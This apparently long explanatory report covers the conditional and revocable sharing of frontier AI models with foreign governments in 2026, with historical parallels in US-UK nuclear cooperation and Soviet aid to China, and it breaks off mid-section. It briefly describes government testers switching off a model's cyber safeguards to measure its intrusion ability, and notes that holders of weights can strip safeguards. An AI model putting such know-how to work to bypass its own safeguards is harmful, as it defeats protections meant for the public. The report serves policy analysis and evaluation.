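# Conditional and revocable sharing of frontier AI with foreign governments

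## What is provided, on what conditions, and what can be taken back

In September 2026 the White House asked the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new AI models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until US officials had tested them, Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). UK AISI is the British government body that tests such models. Washington reversed course after British lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Britain's AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, though he did not list them all. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,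 minister says*.

In conditional and revocable sharing, the practice behind that episode, a state that controls an advanced capability lets a foreign government use it, attaches conditions, and keeps some power to narrow or end the arrangement. The practice is much older than AI, and states have shared nuclear technology, satellite services and intelligence on such terms. The supplier state is the one whose law or influence determines whether the capability may go abroad, and the recipient government is the foreign government or agency that asks for it or receives it. AI adds a third party, the developer, which is the company that builds and runs the model and has its own reasons for agreeing or refusing. The disputes of 2026 concern access to American frontier models, the most capable models existing at the time.

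How much a supplier can take back depends mostly on what it gave. A supplier that provides access through an online account can still withdraw it, even if it promised a long friendship.

### What a government can receive

The most limited form of sharing is to provide only results. The supplier, or somebody it trusts, runs the model and passes on a test report or a list of flaws in a piece of software. Britain has itself provided results of this kind. In April 2026 UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports the British technology secretary as saying that other countries then wanted to learn from the work. Those governments could do so without access to the model.

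With hosted access, the recipient sends requests to a model that stays on the supplier's servers. The developer can end this access quickly by closing the account. In June 2026, Anthropic received a government letter at 5:21pm Eastern time and announced the same day that it was disabling two models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

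Evaluation access often uses the same connection for a different purpose: a government body tests what the model can do and how it might fail, rather than using it in operations. In Britain this rests on voluntary agreements. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced one of the more formal ones, a memorandum of understanding between Google DeepMind and the institute on security and safety research. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the European Union's AI Act gives the EU's AI Office statutory power to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. It also observes that nobody has settled what "appropriate" access for an evaluator means. Access can be limited to a chat window or go much further. When OpenAI signed up four private evaluators in late 2026, it offered them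 saved copies of models from different points in training, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A government may also ask for a model with fewer safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from carrying out certain requests, and a developer can vary them without building a new model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, but only participants in trusted access programmes can use Mythos. A cyber agency may find access worth having only if the safeguards are reduced, because it cannot use a model that refuses to build an attack to test whether a suspected flaw is real.

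The UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models give an idea of what a version with reduced safeguards can reveal. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute switched off the cyber safeguards and had the models attack a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, on a test that the institute had expected to use for months. The institute cautions that these results do not describe the public version, which is also why a government would want access to the version with reduced safeguards.

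Chips and data centres are physical goods that a recipient can use to train its own models or run other people's. A supplier state that changes its mind can stop selling replacements and updates, but the machines already installed will keep working. How much control the recipient has also depends on who operates the data centre. If an American cloud company runs it, the arrangement is more like hosted access, and recipients know this. According to RUSI, Microsoft tried to reassure European customers by pledging to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. The pledge does not settle whether service would continue during the court case.

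Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the supplier and remove its safeguards, and the developer receives no log of the holder's requests. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, argues that if China is stealing weights from American companies, it has more extensive access to those models than the US government has. The theft is his conjecture, but the comparison is sound. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these can serve as a fallback.

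Finally, a supplier can send experts or train the recipient's staff. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, share model access and allow transfers of expert staff, according to *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* by the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The supplier can call its engineers home within days, but the recipient keeps what they taught.

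| What the recipient gets | What the supplier keeps | How fast it can be withdrawn | What the recipient still has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished results | The model and all further use of it | Never; the supplier can only stop sending more | The findings: vulnerabilities already found stay known |
| Hosted access | The model, its weights and usually the logs | Hours | Past answers, completed repairs, practised staff |
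| Evaluation access | The same, plus the decision to release | Hours; or the developer just does not offer the next model | Test results and test methods |
| A model with fewer safeguards | The same, plus control of the filters | Hours, or by degrees as filters come back on | Knowledge of what the unfiltered model can do |
| Chips and data centres | Newer chips, spare parts, software updates | Years for chips the recipient runs itself; hours if the supplier's company runs the site | Chips that work but age |
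| Model weights | Later versions | Practically never | A copy that keeps running and that the recipient can alter |
| Training or embedded engineers | Its own staff | Days | Skills and procedures |

The more valuable forms of sharing in this table are not necessarily more permanent. A finished result gives the recipient very little but cannot be taken back, while hosted access to the best model in the world gives a great deal but can be withdrawn overnight. A recipient that doubts its supplier therefore has a reason to quickly turn access into things that nobody can withdraw, such as repaired software and trained staff.

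### The usual conditions

The simplest condition limits who may use the model. Anthropic provides Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, the latter developed in coordination with the US government, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*. When the supplier state itself approves the organisations, they form a trusted partner list. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported an early case. RUSI objects that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one, since it does not specify what the partner may do with the model.

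Permitted purposes are meant to fill that gap. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first programme for Mythos, gave selected companies and agencies the model to fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. But finding a vulnerability in your own software takes the same skill as finding one in a rival's, and the two requests can look identical to the developer.

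Logging requests and answers lets the developer check whether a user keeps to the agreed purpose, and there is no obvious alternative. But a foreign government that accepts logging may be leaving a record of its most vulnerable software with a company under another state's law. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic has announced a system that stores customers' data on infrastructure the customers control while still guarding against misuse, which would meet part of the objection.

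Conditions on location specify where the machines or the users must be. A ban on onward transfer stops the recipient from passing the capability to another government or to a contractor. Such a ban is fairly easy to enforce for a hosted account and much harder for chips, which somebody can resell. Security standards require the recipient to protect what it gets, or to submit to inspection first. For instance, OpenAI requires an additional security review before it widens access to the riskier cyber abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber.

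A supplier can also share only older versions. When access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped in June, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The White House made a milder request of the same kind in September, asking for American testing first and British testing afterwards. Stan relates that an official told Politico the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim for a supplier. How much this matters to a body like UK AISI depends on the length of the wait, because a tester who sees a model only after its release can no longer influence the release.

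Time limits deserve more attention than they get. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for the government to have thirty days of access to models before release. RUSI asks whether this access is "time-bound and revocable", and whether the period is the minimum the task needs or just what the parties managed to negotiate. A foreign government receiving access has even more reason to want the answers in writing.

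### A company's refusal and a state's order

A developer can refuse a government access under its own terms of service, for commercial or safety reasons or without explanation. The refusal covers only that developer's models, so the government can try a competitor. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before the model's launch on 1 September, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

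A developer must follow a state's order even if it would prefer not to, and the state can issue the same order to every company under its law. Switching suppliers then helps the recipient only if it can find a supplier in another country.

In practice it is often hard to tell whether the state or the company has withdrawn access, which leaves the recipient unsure whom to persuade. The US order of 12 June 2026 told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses, it did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying, so American users lost access because of the company's choice rather than the order itself. The September request was apparently not a legal command, but Anthropic appears to have gone along with it. RUSI remarks of the US government's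 own early access that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", and a company that expects a command may act before it is given.

States give such orders mainly through export control. A government lists the goods, software and technology that may not leave the country without permission. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad applies to its own government for an export licence, naming the item, the destination, the user and the intended use. Officials can refuse, agree, or agree with conditions like those described above, and they can later change or revoke the licence. The recipient government is usually not a party to the licence, so it has little legal standing to complain when the terms change.

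US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. An engineer may therefore need a licence to show a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same US office.

Applying this idea to hosted models stretches it considerably. The June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The law firm warns clients that, besides logging in directly, a foreign employee may unknowingly use a restricted model through an office tool or an automated agent that sends it requests in the background. This is advice to cautious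 businesses, not regulatory text. If the advice is right, the control differs in kind from one that stops a colleague from learning how a technology works. It restricts use, since a person who queries a hosted model gets an answer but learns nothing about the weights.

### Six months of scanning, then a cut-off

Suppose a cyber agency looks after 600 government programs and gets hosted access to a newly released frontier model with reduced safeguards. (All figures here are invented.) Each month it scans 80 programs, finds five serious flaws in each, and repairs 300 flaws. After six months it has scanned 480 programs, found 2,400 flaws and repaired 1,800. The supplier state then orders the developer to close foreign accounts.

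The agency keeps the 1,800 repairs. It also has written descriptions of the other 600 flaws, which it can fix in two months at its usual pace, or more slowly if it relied on the model to draft the repairs. Its main risk is in the 120 programs it never reached. At the same rate of flaws per program, these contain another 600, and the agency does not know where they are.

The completed scans then go out of date. If departments substantially rewrite 24 of the scanned programs each month, then six months after the cut-off only 336 of the 600 programs are still much as they were when the model checked them. Coverage has fallen from 80% to 56%, although nothing more has been withdrawn.

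The agency could switch to a model with openly available weights. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. If that gap held, an open model available on the day of the cut-off would roughly match the model the agency started with. The agency would need its own chips and people to run it, and RUSI thinks closed models are still better at the hardest kinds of exploitation. Even with an open model, the agency would not return to its earlier position, because it would have fallen behind whoever can still use the newest models, and some of those users may be attackers. A University of Surrey white paper addresses this danger for British infrastructure. According to the university's summary, *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for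 the UK* (2026), frontier AI is increasingly important to both attackers and defenders of networks, and Washington has shown that it can withdraw American models by decree.

The contract's terms on notice and record-keeping matter a lot here. At 80 programs a month, six weeks' notice would have let the agency finish its first pass, which is probably worth more to it than any general assurance of partnership. If the developer logged the work and still holds the records, a foreign company has a list of 600 unfixed security flaws in the agency's systems, and it keeps that list after the cut-off.

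The supplier state has stopped little besides future scanning. If it feared that the agency would use the model against other countries' software, it has prevented further use of that kind, but the agency's staff still know whatever they learned in six months. A supplier with that worry would have done better to limit the permitted purposes at the start.

### Refusal, partial provision, restriction

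In such dealings, the supplier may tend to refuse at first, then provide part of what the recipient wanted, perhaps hosted access instead of weights, or last year's model instead of this year's, and later restrict what it has provided. It restricts by adding conditions or by a cut-off, which means withdrawing a capability that the recipient was already using or had been promised.

There are plausible reasons for such a sequence, though they do not show that it usually happens. A supplier with a long lead gains little by sharing. As the lead shrinks, or as the recipient threatens to build its own system or buy elsewhere, the supplier loses less by sharing something than by sharing nothing, and it gets money, goodwill and some influence in return. Later, the old terms may look too loose because the capability has grown more dangerous, the government has changed, or the supplier has learned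 something alarming about the recipient.

A restriction can evidently be a stage in a negotiation as well as the end of one. UK AISI had early access to leading models before the restriction in the autumn, and no earlier refusal has been reported. Access returned at least in part within weeks, and by December the institute had published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI said the institute had received before release. After the June order, Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, while Mythos 5 stayed with approved organisations, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*.

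The pattern would be doubtful if many arrangements started generously, if partial provision commonly lasted for decades, or if recipients regularly won back what they had lost. Any collection of famous cases will also make restriction look more likely than it is, because cut-offs make news and leave angry letters in the archives, while arrangements that both sides quietly renew every year leave few records.

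## American nuclear cooperation with Britain, cut off and restored, 1943–1963

The United States once cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, but the two governments have maintained a nuclear agreement since 1958. Britain, which later sought cooperation, at first turned it down. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists set out the steps needed to build a uranium bomb, and Britain became the first state to decide to acquire one. When President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, the British showed no enthusiasm, Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Winston Churchill, had warned him that whoever owned the enrichment plant could dictate terms to everybody else. However much he trusted his neighbour, Cherwell wrote, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

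In 1942 Britain could not find the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American Manhattan Project was growing fast. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists into the project, so Churchill had to bargain for the cooperation Roosevelt had offered him in 1941.

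### What Roosevelt and Churchill promised

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Under its terms, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other. Each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to a third country. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw after the war from the industry the United States was paying for. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work.

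The Quebec Agreement promised Britain less information than later British complaints suggest. Scientists working on the same part of the research in the two countries would exchange everything. Information about the design, construction and operation of large plants would be shared under special arrangements, which the committee would approve where they helped to finish the bomb "at the earliest moment". The preamble gives "the present War" as the reason for pooling effort, and the agreement does not promise any information after the war.

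The Americans shared only part of what they had. The first members of a team of 19 British scientists reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, in December 1943, according to the British Academy. No British scientist got into Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium. R. Gordon Arneson, who later advised the US Secretary of State on atomic energy, said in the *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990) that this was deliberate and that the Americans had kept the British away from plutonium "altogether". That is an overstatement, because Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, learned enough there about the plutonium bomb to be of great help to the Soviet Union.

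Britain exercised its right of consent as a formality. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) describes minor discussion between Churchill and Anderson about the proper form for agreeing to the use of the bomb. Churchill initialled his agreement on 1 July 1945, before the weapon's first test.

A note of a conversation at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944 recorded the promise about the postwar years. The two countries would keep working together fully on weapons and commercial uses after they had beaten Japan. This collaboration would end only "by joint agreement", so on paper the United States could not end it alone.

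### Why the promise did not hold

Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the Hyde Park note, according to Brown. When he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the note in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, and a trusted officer carried it. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, doubted that the photocopy was genuine, according to the UK Defence Journal. Arneson told Johnson that the American copy went missing because a naval officer saw "tube alloys", the British code name for the atomic project, thought it meant torpedo tubes and put the paper in a Navy file. Arneson said this happened to the Quebec Agreement, but the story fits the Hyde Park note better.

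The lost paper mattered less than the kind of promise it contained. Arneson thought that the Quebec Agreement, as an agreement between executives, bound only the men who had signed it. By the end of July 1945, Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office. Some of Roosevelt's advisers worried that he had exceeded his war powers. The agreement had little more formal backing in London. Churchill defended it in the Commons as "solemn, formal, and official", but admitted in the same exchange that neither country had ratified it (Hansard, 1954). Clement Attlee, Churchill's wartime deputy, recalled that even the War Cabinet had learned only that some agreement existed, and Churchill did not dispute this.

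Attlee, by then prime minister, tried to replace the wartime papers with a firmer agreement. In November 1945 he, President Truman and the Canadian prime minister signed a short memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation". The arrangement broke down within months, as Arneson relates in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The American members of the Combined Policy Committee pointed out that the new United Nations Charter required states to register their agreements, and that publishing a deal with Britain might damage the UN talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain had also announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials thought the country dangerously exposed in a future war.

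Attlee told Truman that Britain had given up its own projects during the war and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. He complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium ore, which benefited them, but held back where Britain would benefit. Truman answered that he had never understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover the design and operation of plants, and would not have signed on that basis. Truman's reading resembles the distinction in the Quebec text between science and plant design, while Attlee's is closer to the Hyde Park note, which has no such distinction. Before one meeting with the British, Groves told Arneson and a colleague, "don't give an inch, but be polite about it." The publisher's description of Gowing's *Independence and Deterrence*, the official history of the British project from 1945 to 1952, calls the negotiations "traumatic".

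The exchange had therefore shrunk a good deal before Congress ended most of what remained. The Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, became law on 1 August 1946. It moved the American programme from the army to a civilian commission, created a category of "restricted data" that covered civilian as well as military information, and made communicating such data punishable by death. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) allowed the United States to share even industrial knowledge only when "effective and enforceable safeguards" against its destructive use existed, and it made no exception for Britain.

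McMahon's first draft had allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. While Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Most members of Congress did not know that a promise to Britain existed. On 12 May 1947, Under-Secretary of State Dean Acheson disclosed it to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the subject for both houses. According to Arneson, several members walked out.

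Churchill showed Senator McMahon the Quebec Agreement in January 1952, as he later told the Commons (Hansard, 1954). The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes McMahon as replying that if he and his colleagues had seen it, "there would have been no McMahon Act". This is doubtful, because the idea of asking Britain's permission to use the bomb was what outraged the committee in 1947. If Congress had known of the agreement in 1946, it might have repudiated it and passed the Act anyway. The agreement was also not completely secret, since a British MP said in 1951 that he had given the Commons some details of it in October 1945 (Hansard, 1951).

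Even a ratified treaty could have been broken, because Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute. But senators would have had to break it knowingly, and Britain would have had a public commitment to hold them to.

### Uranium ore for information

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries split newly available ore equally, much of it from the Belgian Congo. Britain had few uses for its half yet, so the ore piled up there while the American programme ran short. In late 1947 American negotiators set out to get that stockpile and a larger share of Congo production, and to revise the wartime agreements.

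The result, on 7 January 1948, was a *modus vivendi*, which Arneson explained to Johnson as each side stating how it intends to act without making an agreement. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right of consent over use of the bomb, and the American president lost his say over Britain's industrial use of atomic energy. The United States received all the Congo ore for 1948 and 1949, and Britain received information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. The terms were still unpublished six years later, when an MP asked about them in Parliament (Hansard 1954).

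Britain gave up less than it appears, because it had more ore than it could then use. The bargain's weakness was that Britain could not get the ore back once it was shipped, while Washington could ration the information month by month. In the summer of 1948 Cyril Smith, an American metallurgist, travelled to England to discuss plutonium metallurgy, which Arneson remembered as one of the nine areas. Senators, including McMahon, were furious, and the Atomic Energy Commission called off the mission. Officials found Smith in Scotland before he had told the British anything. Arneson conceded in his memorandum that the United States had been more restrictive than Britain would have liked, and attributed this to the McMahon Act.

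The two governments tried again to reach an agreement in 1949. Under the American plan, the United States and Canada would make most of the weapons, and some components would be stored in Britain. American officials also wanted the British to stop building a third reactor. Arneson summed up the British response as "Nuts to that". In early 1950 Fuchs, by then head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, confessed to passing bomb secrets to Moscow. The talks then stalled, in what Acheson called a "deep freezer".

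Arneson believed an agreement had been very close, while Brown thinks Fuchs ended only a "small prospect" of one. Brown's judgement fits Arneson's own evidence better, since the British had rejected a central condition and the Joint Committee had agreed only to negotiations, subject to its approval. Even so, the Fuchs case gave American opponents of sharing a strong argument. Another Harwell physicist, Bruno Pontecorvo, disappeared to the Soviet Union that October. Donald Maclean, who defected in 1951, was the diplomat who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington and had told the Americans in 1948 that Britain was building a bomb.

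### Britain's own weapons

A small group of British ministers had secretly decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued, "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain tested a plutonium device off the coast of Australia in October 1952. William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos, and Congress could not take back what he and his colleagues remembered from the wartime exchange. Arneson described British knowledge in 1945 as "only bits and pieces", but it spared the British from starting at the beginning.

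Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, but this was not enough to restore cooperation. A month later, the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device, and Britain was years behind again. Churchill, back in office since 1951, learned of that test's effects in February 1954 from a newspaper report of a congressman's speech. He told MPs he was "astounded", because Britain was spending heavily on shelters and anti-aircraft guns designed for smaller bombs (Hansard, 1954). In April he claimed that Britain had reached "an independent position", but confirmed that no agreement existed on exchanging weapons designs (Hansard, 1954).

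Congress loosened the law in stages. *Public Law 235* (October 1951) amended it to allow the sharing of some restricted data, under conditions that included a presidential decision and notice to the Joint Committee. Arneson recalled that the amendment mainly helped dealings with Canada. A broader revision in 1954 let American officials discuss the general characteristics of nuclear weapons with NATO allies. Britain gained little from it in practice, partly because Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's adviser on atomic affairs, was less willing to share than the president was.

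In July 1954 the British cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. Britain carried out its first successful two-stage test in November 1957 and tested an improved design in April 1958.

### Why Washington resumed sharing

Britain regained access in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Americans suddenly feared Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, now prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower: "What are we going to do about these Russians?" He went to Washington, and on 25 October Eisenhower promised to seek a change in the law. Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test came two weeks after that promise, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation most flattering to Britain, that Washington had to respect another maker of hydrogen bombs.

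Sputnik explains the timing well, but not why Britain benefited so much more than other allies, since all of NATO faced the same Soviet missiles. Under the amended Atomic Energy Act of July 1958, the United States could share sensitive information on weapons design only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons, and only Britain met that test. Congress may have written the condition to fit a choice it had already made. The condition still made sense for a supplier worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, because American help would not turn an ally that already had the bomb into a new nuclear power.

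Alliance politics also played a part. Macmillan and Eisenhower had been friends during the war, American aircraft used British bases, and the US Air Force had decided in the summer of 1956 to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force. According to Brown, it decided to share them because the new British bombers were coming into service. That is better evidence for the value of having one's own forces than anything that followed Britain's 1952 nuclear test. Having a bomb was not enough by itself, since France tested one in 1960 and received no comparable agreement.

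The Suez crisis explains less of why nuclear cooperation resumed. In late 1956 Washington refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt, and talks on placing American Thor missiles in Britain stopped. Both leaders strongly wanted to repair relations in 1957, but they could do that, and largely did, by reviving the Thor plan, which did not require sharing warhead designs.

The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. British weapons made Britain eligible and left the United States with less to lose by sharing, and Sputnik prompted Washington to act when it did. Without Sputnik, Britain's hydrogen bomb might have brought the same result a few years later, though the long wait after 1952 gives reason to doubt it.

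The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect on 4 August. It allowed them to exchange classified information on weapons design, military planning and training, and let Britain buy an American reactor for a submarine. A 1959 amendment added nuclear materials and the non-nuclear parts of weapons. The agreement does not allow the transfer of complete nuclear weapons, and neither side may pass on what it receives to another country without permission.

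### Skybolt and Polaris

Within five years the United States cut Britain off again, this time from a weapon it had promised but not yet delivered. In 1960 Eisenhower agreed to supply Skybolt, a bomber-launched ballistic missile that American engineers were still developing. Britain cancelled Blue Streak, its own land-based missile, and counted on Skybolt to keep its bombers useful against improving Soviet air defences. Macmillan also let American missile submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland. The governments did not formally link the two deals, but British ministers saw them as parts of one bargain.

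In late 1962 the Kennedy administration decided to cancel Skybolt. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, cited its cost and failed tests, and the United States had other missiles that could serve the same purpose. None of these reasons concerned British conduct. But because Britain had given up its alternative to Skybolt and McNamara had publicly criticised small national nuclear forces that summer, many in London suspected that he wanted to end Britain's nuclear force.

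Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December. Kennedy offered to share the cost of finishing Skybolt, or to supply a less capable missile called Hound Dog. Macmillan insisted on Polaris, the missile American submarines already carried, and Kennedy agreed. In return, Britain would assign its submarines to NATO except where its government decided "supreme national interests" were at stake. Under the Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963, Britain bought the missiles and their launching equipment, and built the submarines and warheads itself. The first submarine went on patrol in 1968.

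Britain took a dozen years to recover the cooperation it lost in 1946, but in 1962 it got a better missile within weeks of losing one it had been promised. This was partly luck, because the United States had a working missile to sell. But Britain could also make its own warheads, Kennedy wanted to keep the Scottish base, and humiliating Macmillan might have brought in a less friendly government. It was also well known in Washington that Eisenhower had made the original promise. The new arrangement left Britain with its own warheads and submarines but more dependent than before on the United States for missiles.

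### What has kept the 1958 agreement in force

Unlike the Hyde Park note, the 1958 agreement had the authority of Congress, which had amended the law to permit it and could have blocked the text. This authority still matters because *42 USC 2161*, as published by OpenJurist, bars the United States from exchanging restricted data with other nations except as a neighbouring section authorises.

The exchange also benefits the United States, whose laboratories get British research and a second team of experts to check their work. Each country has built programmes that rely on the other's. Britain extended the Polaris agreement in the 1980s to buy Trident, the submarine missile it uses today. The missile's British-built warhead depends on cooperation under the 1958 agreement. A sudden end to the exchange would hurt both countries, but Britain much more.

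The original terms made a quick exit difficult. The agreement as a whole lasts until both governments end it. Either could end the exchange of information without the other's consent, but only at the end of a fixed term, at first ten years and then five, and with at least a year's notice. The part on transfers of materials and equipment had an expiry date, which the governments repeatedly extended, the last time by ten years in 2014. They removed the date in 2024. The two governments still decide jointly what information to exchange, so Washington can withhold a particular design without ending the agreement.

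## Soviet nuclear aid to China, 1954–1964

While the United States was restoring nuclear cooperation with Britain, the Soviet Union was helping China build a nuclear industry. Moscow first declined to help with weapons, then promised China a sample atomic bomb, withheld it in 1959 and called its experts home in 1960. China tested its own bomb in October 1964. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, reconstruct these dealings from Chinese and Russian archives, memoirs and interviews. They describe in detail what China asked for and received, but rely more on the order of events to explain Soviet motives.

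Stalin had shared almost nothing. In 1949 he refused to let Liu Shaoqi, Mao Zedong's deputy, tour Soviet nuclear sites, and showed the Chinese visitors an educational film instead. He was willing to protect allies with Soviet nuclear weapons, but not to help them make their own.

### Research aid, 1954–1957

Nikita Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, while he was still competing with other Soviet leaders to succeed Stalin. Mao told him that China was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. Khrushchev was surprised and answered that China should spend its scarce money on its economy, since Soviet weapons already protected the country, but he offered a small reactor for research and training. Shen and Xia think he made even this offer only because he needed Mao's support for his position at home. He also had good reasons to go no further, because the Soviet Union wanted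 to remain the only nuclear power in the communist bloc and was discussing arms control with the United States.

Mao did not want to depend on Soviet protection. In autumn 1954 China was shelling Jinmen (Quemoy), an island just off its coast where Taiwan's Nationalist government kept troops, and the United States had threatened China with nuclear attack. On 15 January 1955, after geologists reported finding uranium, Chinese leaders approved a secret nuclear weapons programme. Two days later the Soviet government publicly offered China and several East European countries help with peaceful atomic energy.

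On 20 January the two countries agreed to search for uranium together. China would mine it, and the Soviet Union could buy whatever China did not need. In April Moscow agreed to help build a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator used for experiments), and to supply fuel, technical literature and training.

Historians disagree about how much the uranium mattered. In *China Builds the Bomb*, John Lewis and Xue Litai argued that the Soviet programme needed Chinese ore, and that Moscow unofficially promised full-scale assistance in the winter of 1955–56 to get it. Shen and Xia reject this. In July 1956 Moscow proposed to withdraw its investment and let China run the mines itself, with Soviet experts staying to help. A government that badly needed the ore would probably have kept its share. Soviet leaders wanted political support more, and they got some. According to the Wilson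 Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, even as it pursued its own weapons.

Soviet training helped China more than Soviet equipment did. In 1956 eleven socialist countries founded a joint nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China a fifth, and all members received the results. Wang Ganchang, a leading Chinese physicist, worked there from 1956 to 1960 and became its vice-director. In May 1957 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Vorobyev brought about a dozen specialists to the Institute of Physics in Beijing, where they wrote courses and supervised experiments. The institute's former head recalled that its nuclear physicists increased from about 60 to 6,000 by the time Vorobyev left in November 1959. The second figure almost certainly includes other staff, but the increase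 was clearly very large.

Nothing the Soviet side handed over in these years mentioned weapons. But Soviet officials knew that China's main purpose was to learn how to make material for a bomb, because the Chinese repeatedly told them so. Moscow did not respond. It had limited its aid to peaceful purposes, although a physicist who learns to run a reactor or handle plutonium can use the same skills in a weapons programme.

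### The promise of a sample bomb

Moscow could not present missiles as peaceful research, and at first it offered much less help with them. In August 1956 China asked for comprehensive aid with a missile programme. A month later the Soviet Union offered places for 50 Chinese students, teachers for Chinese universities and some teaching materials. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who directed the missile work, was "very disappointed". Soviet diplomats were then trying to get the United Nations to ban nuclear tests, and they wanted China's support. China was unlikely to give it without something in return, but the aid it wanted would have undermined the Soviet proposals. In March 1957 Moscow added two sample R-1 missiles, which Soviet engineers had based on the German V-2.

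The recipient could also slow the aid. A 1956 agreement committed the Soviet Union to help build nuclear plants. In July 1957 Nie wrote to the premier, Zhou Enlai, that China had not decided what to do after it had made enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, and recommended postponement (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1957). The following month the deputy foreign minister, Zhang Wentian, asked Moscow to hold back equipment until the two governments had revised the agreement.

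By then Khrushchev had become much more generous. In June 1957 he defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and on 5 July he sent Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the leadership, to China to win Mao's backing. Mao gave it, and on 22 July the chief Soviet adviser in China told Nie that Moscow would provide the help with new defence technology that Nie had requested in June. Soviet defence-industry officials were meeting Chinese representatives by 11 September, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Protocol No. 1 of the Joint Meeting of the Delegations* (1957).

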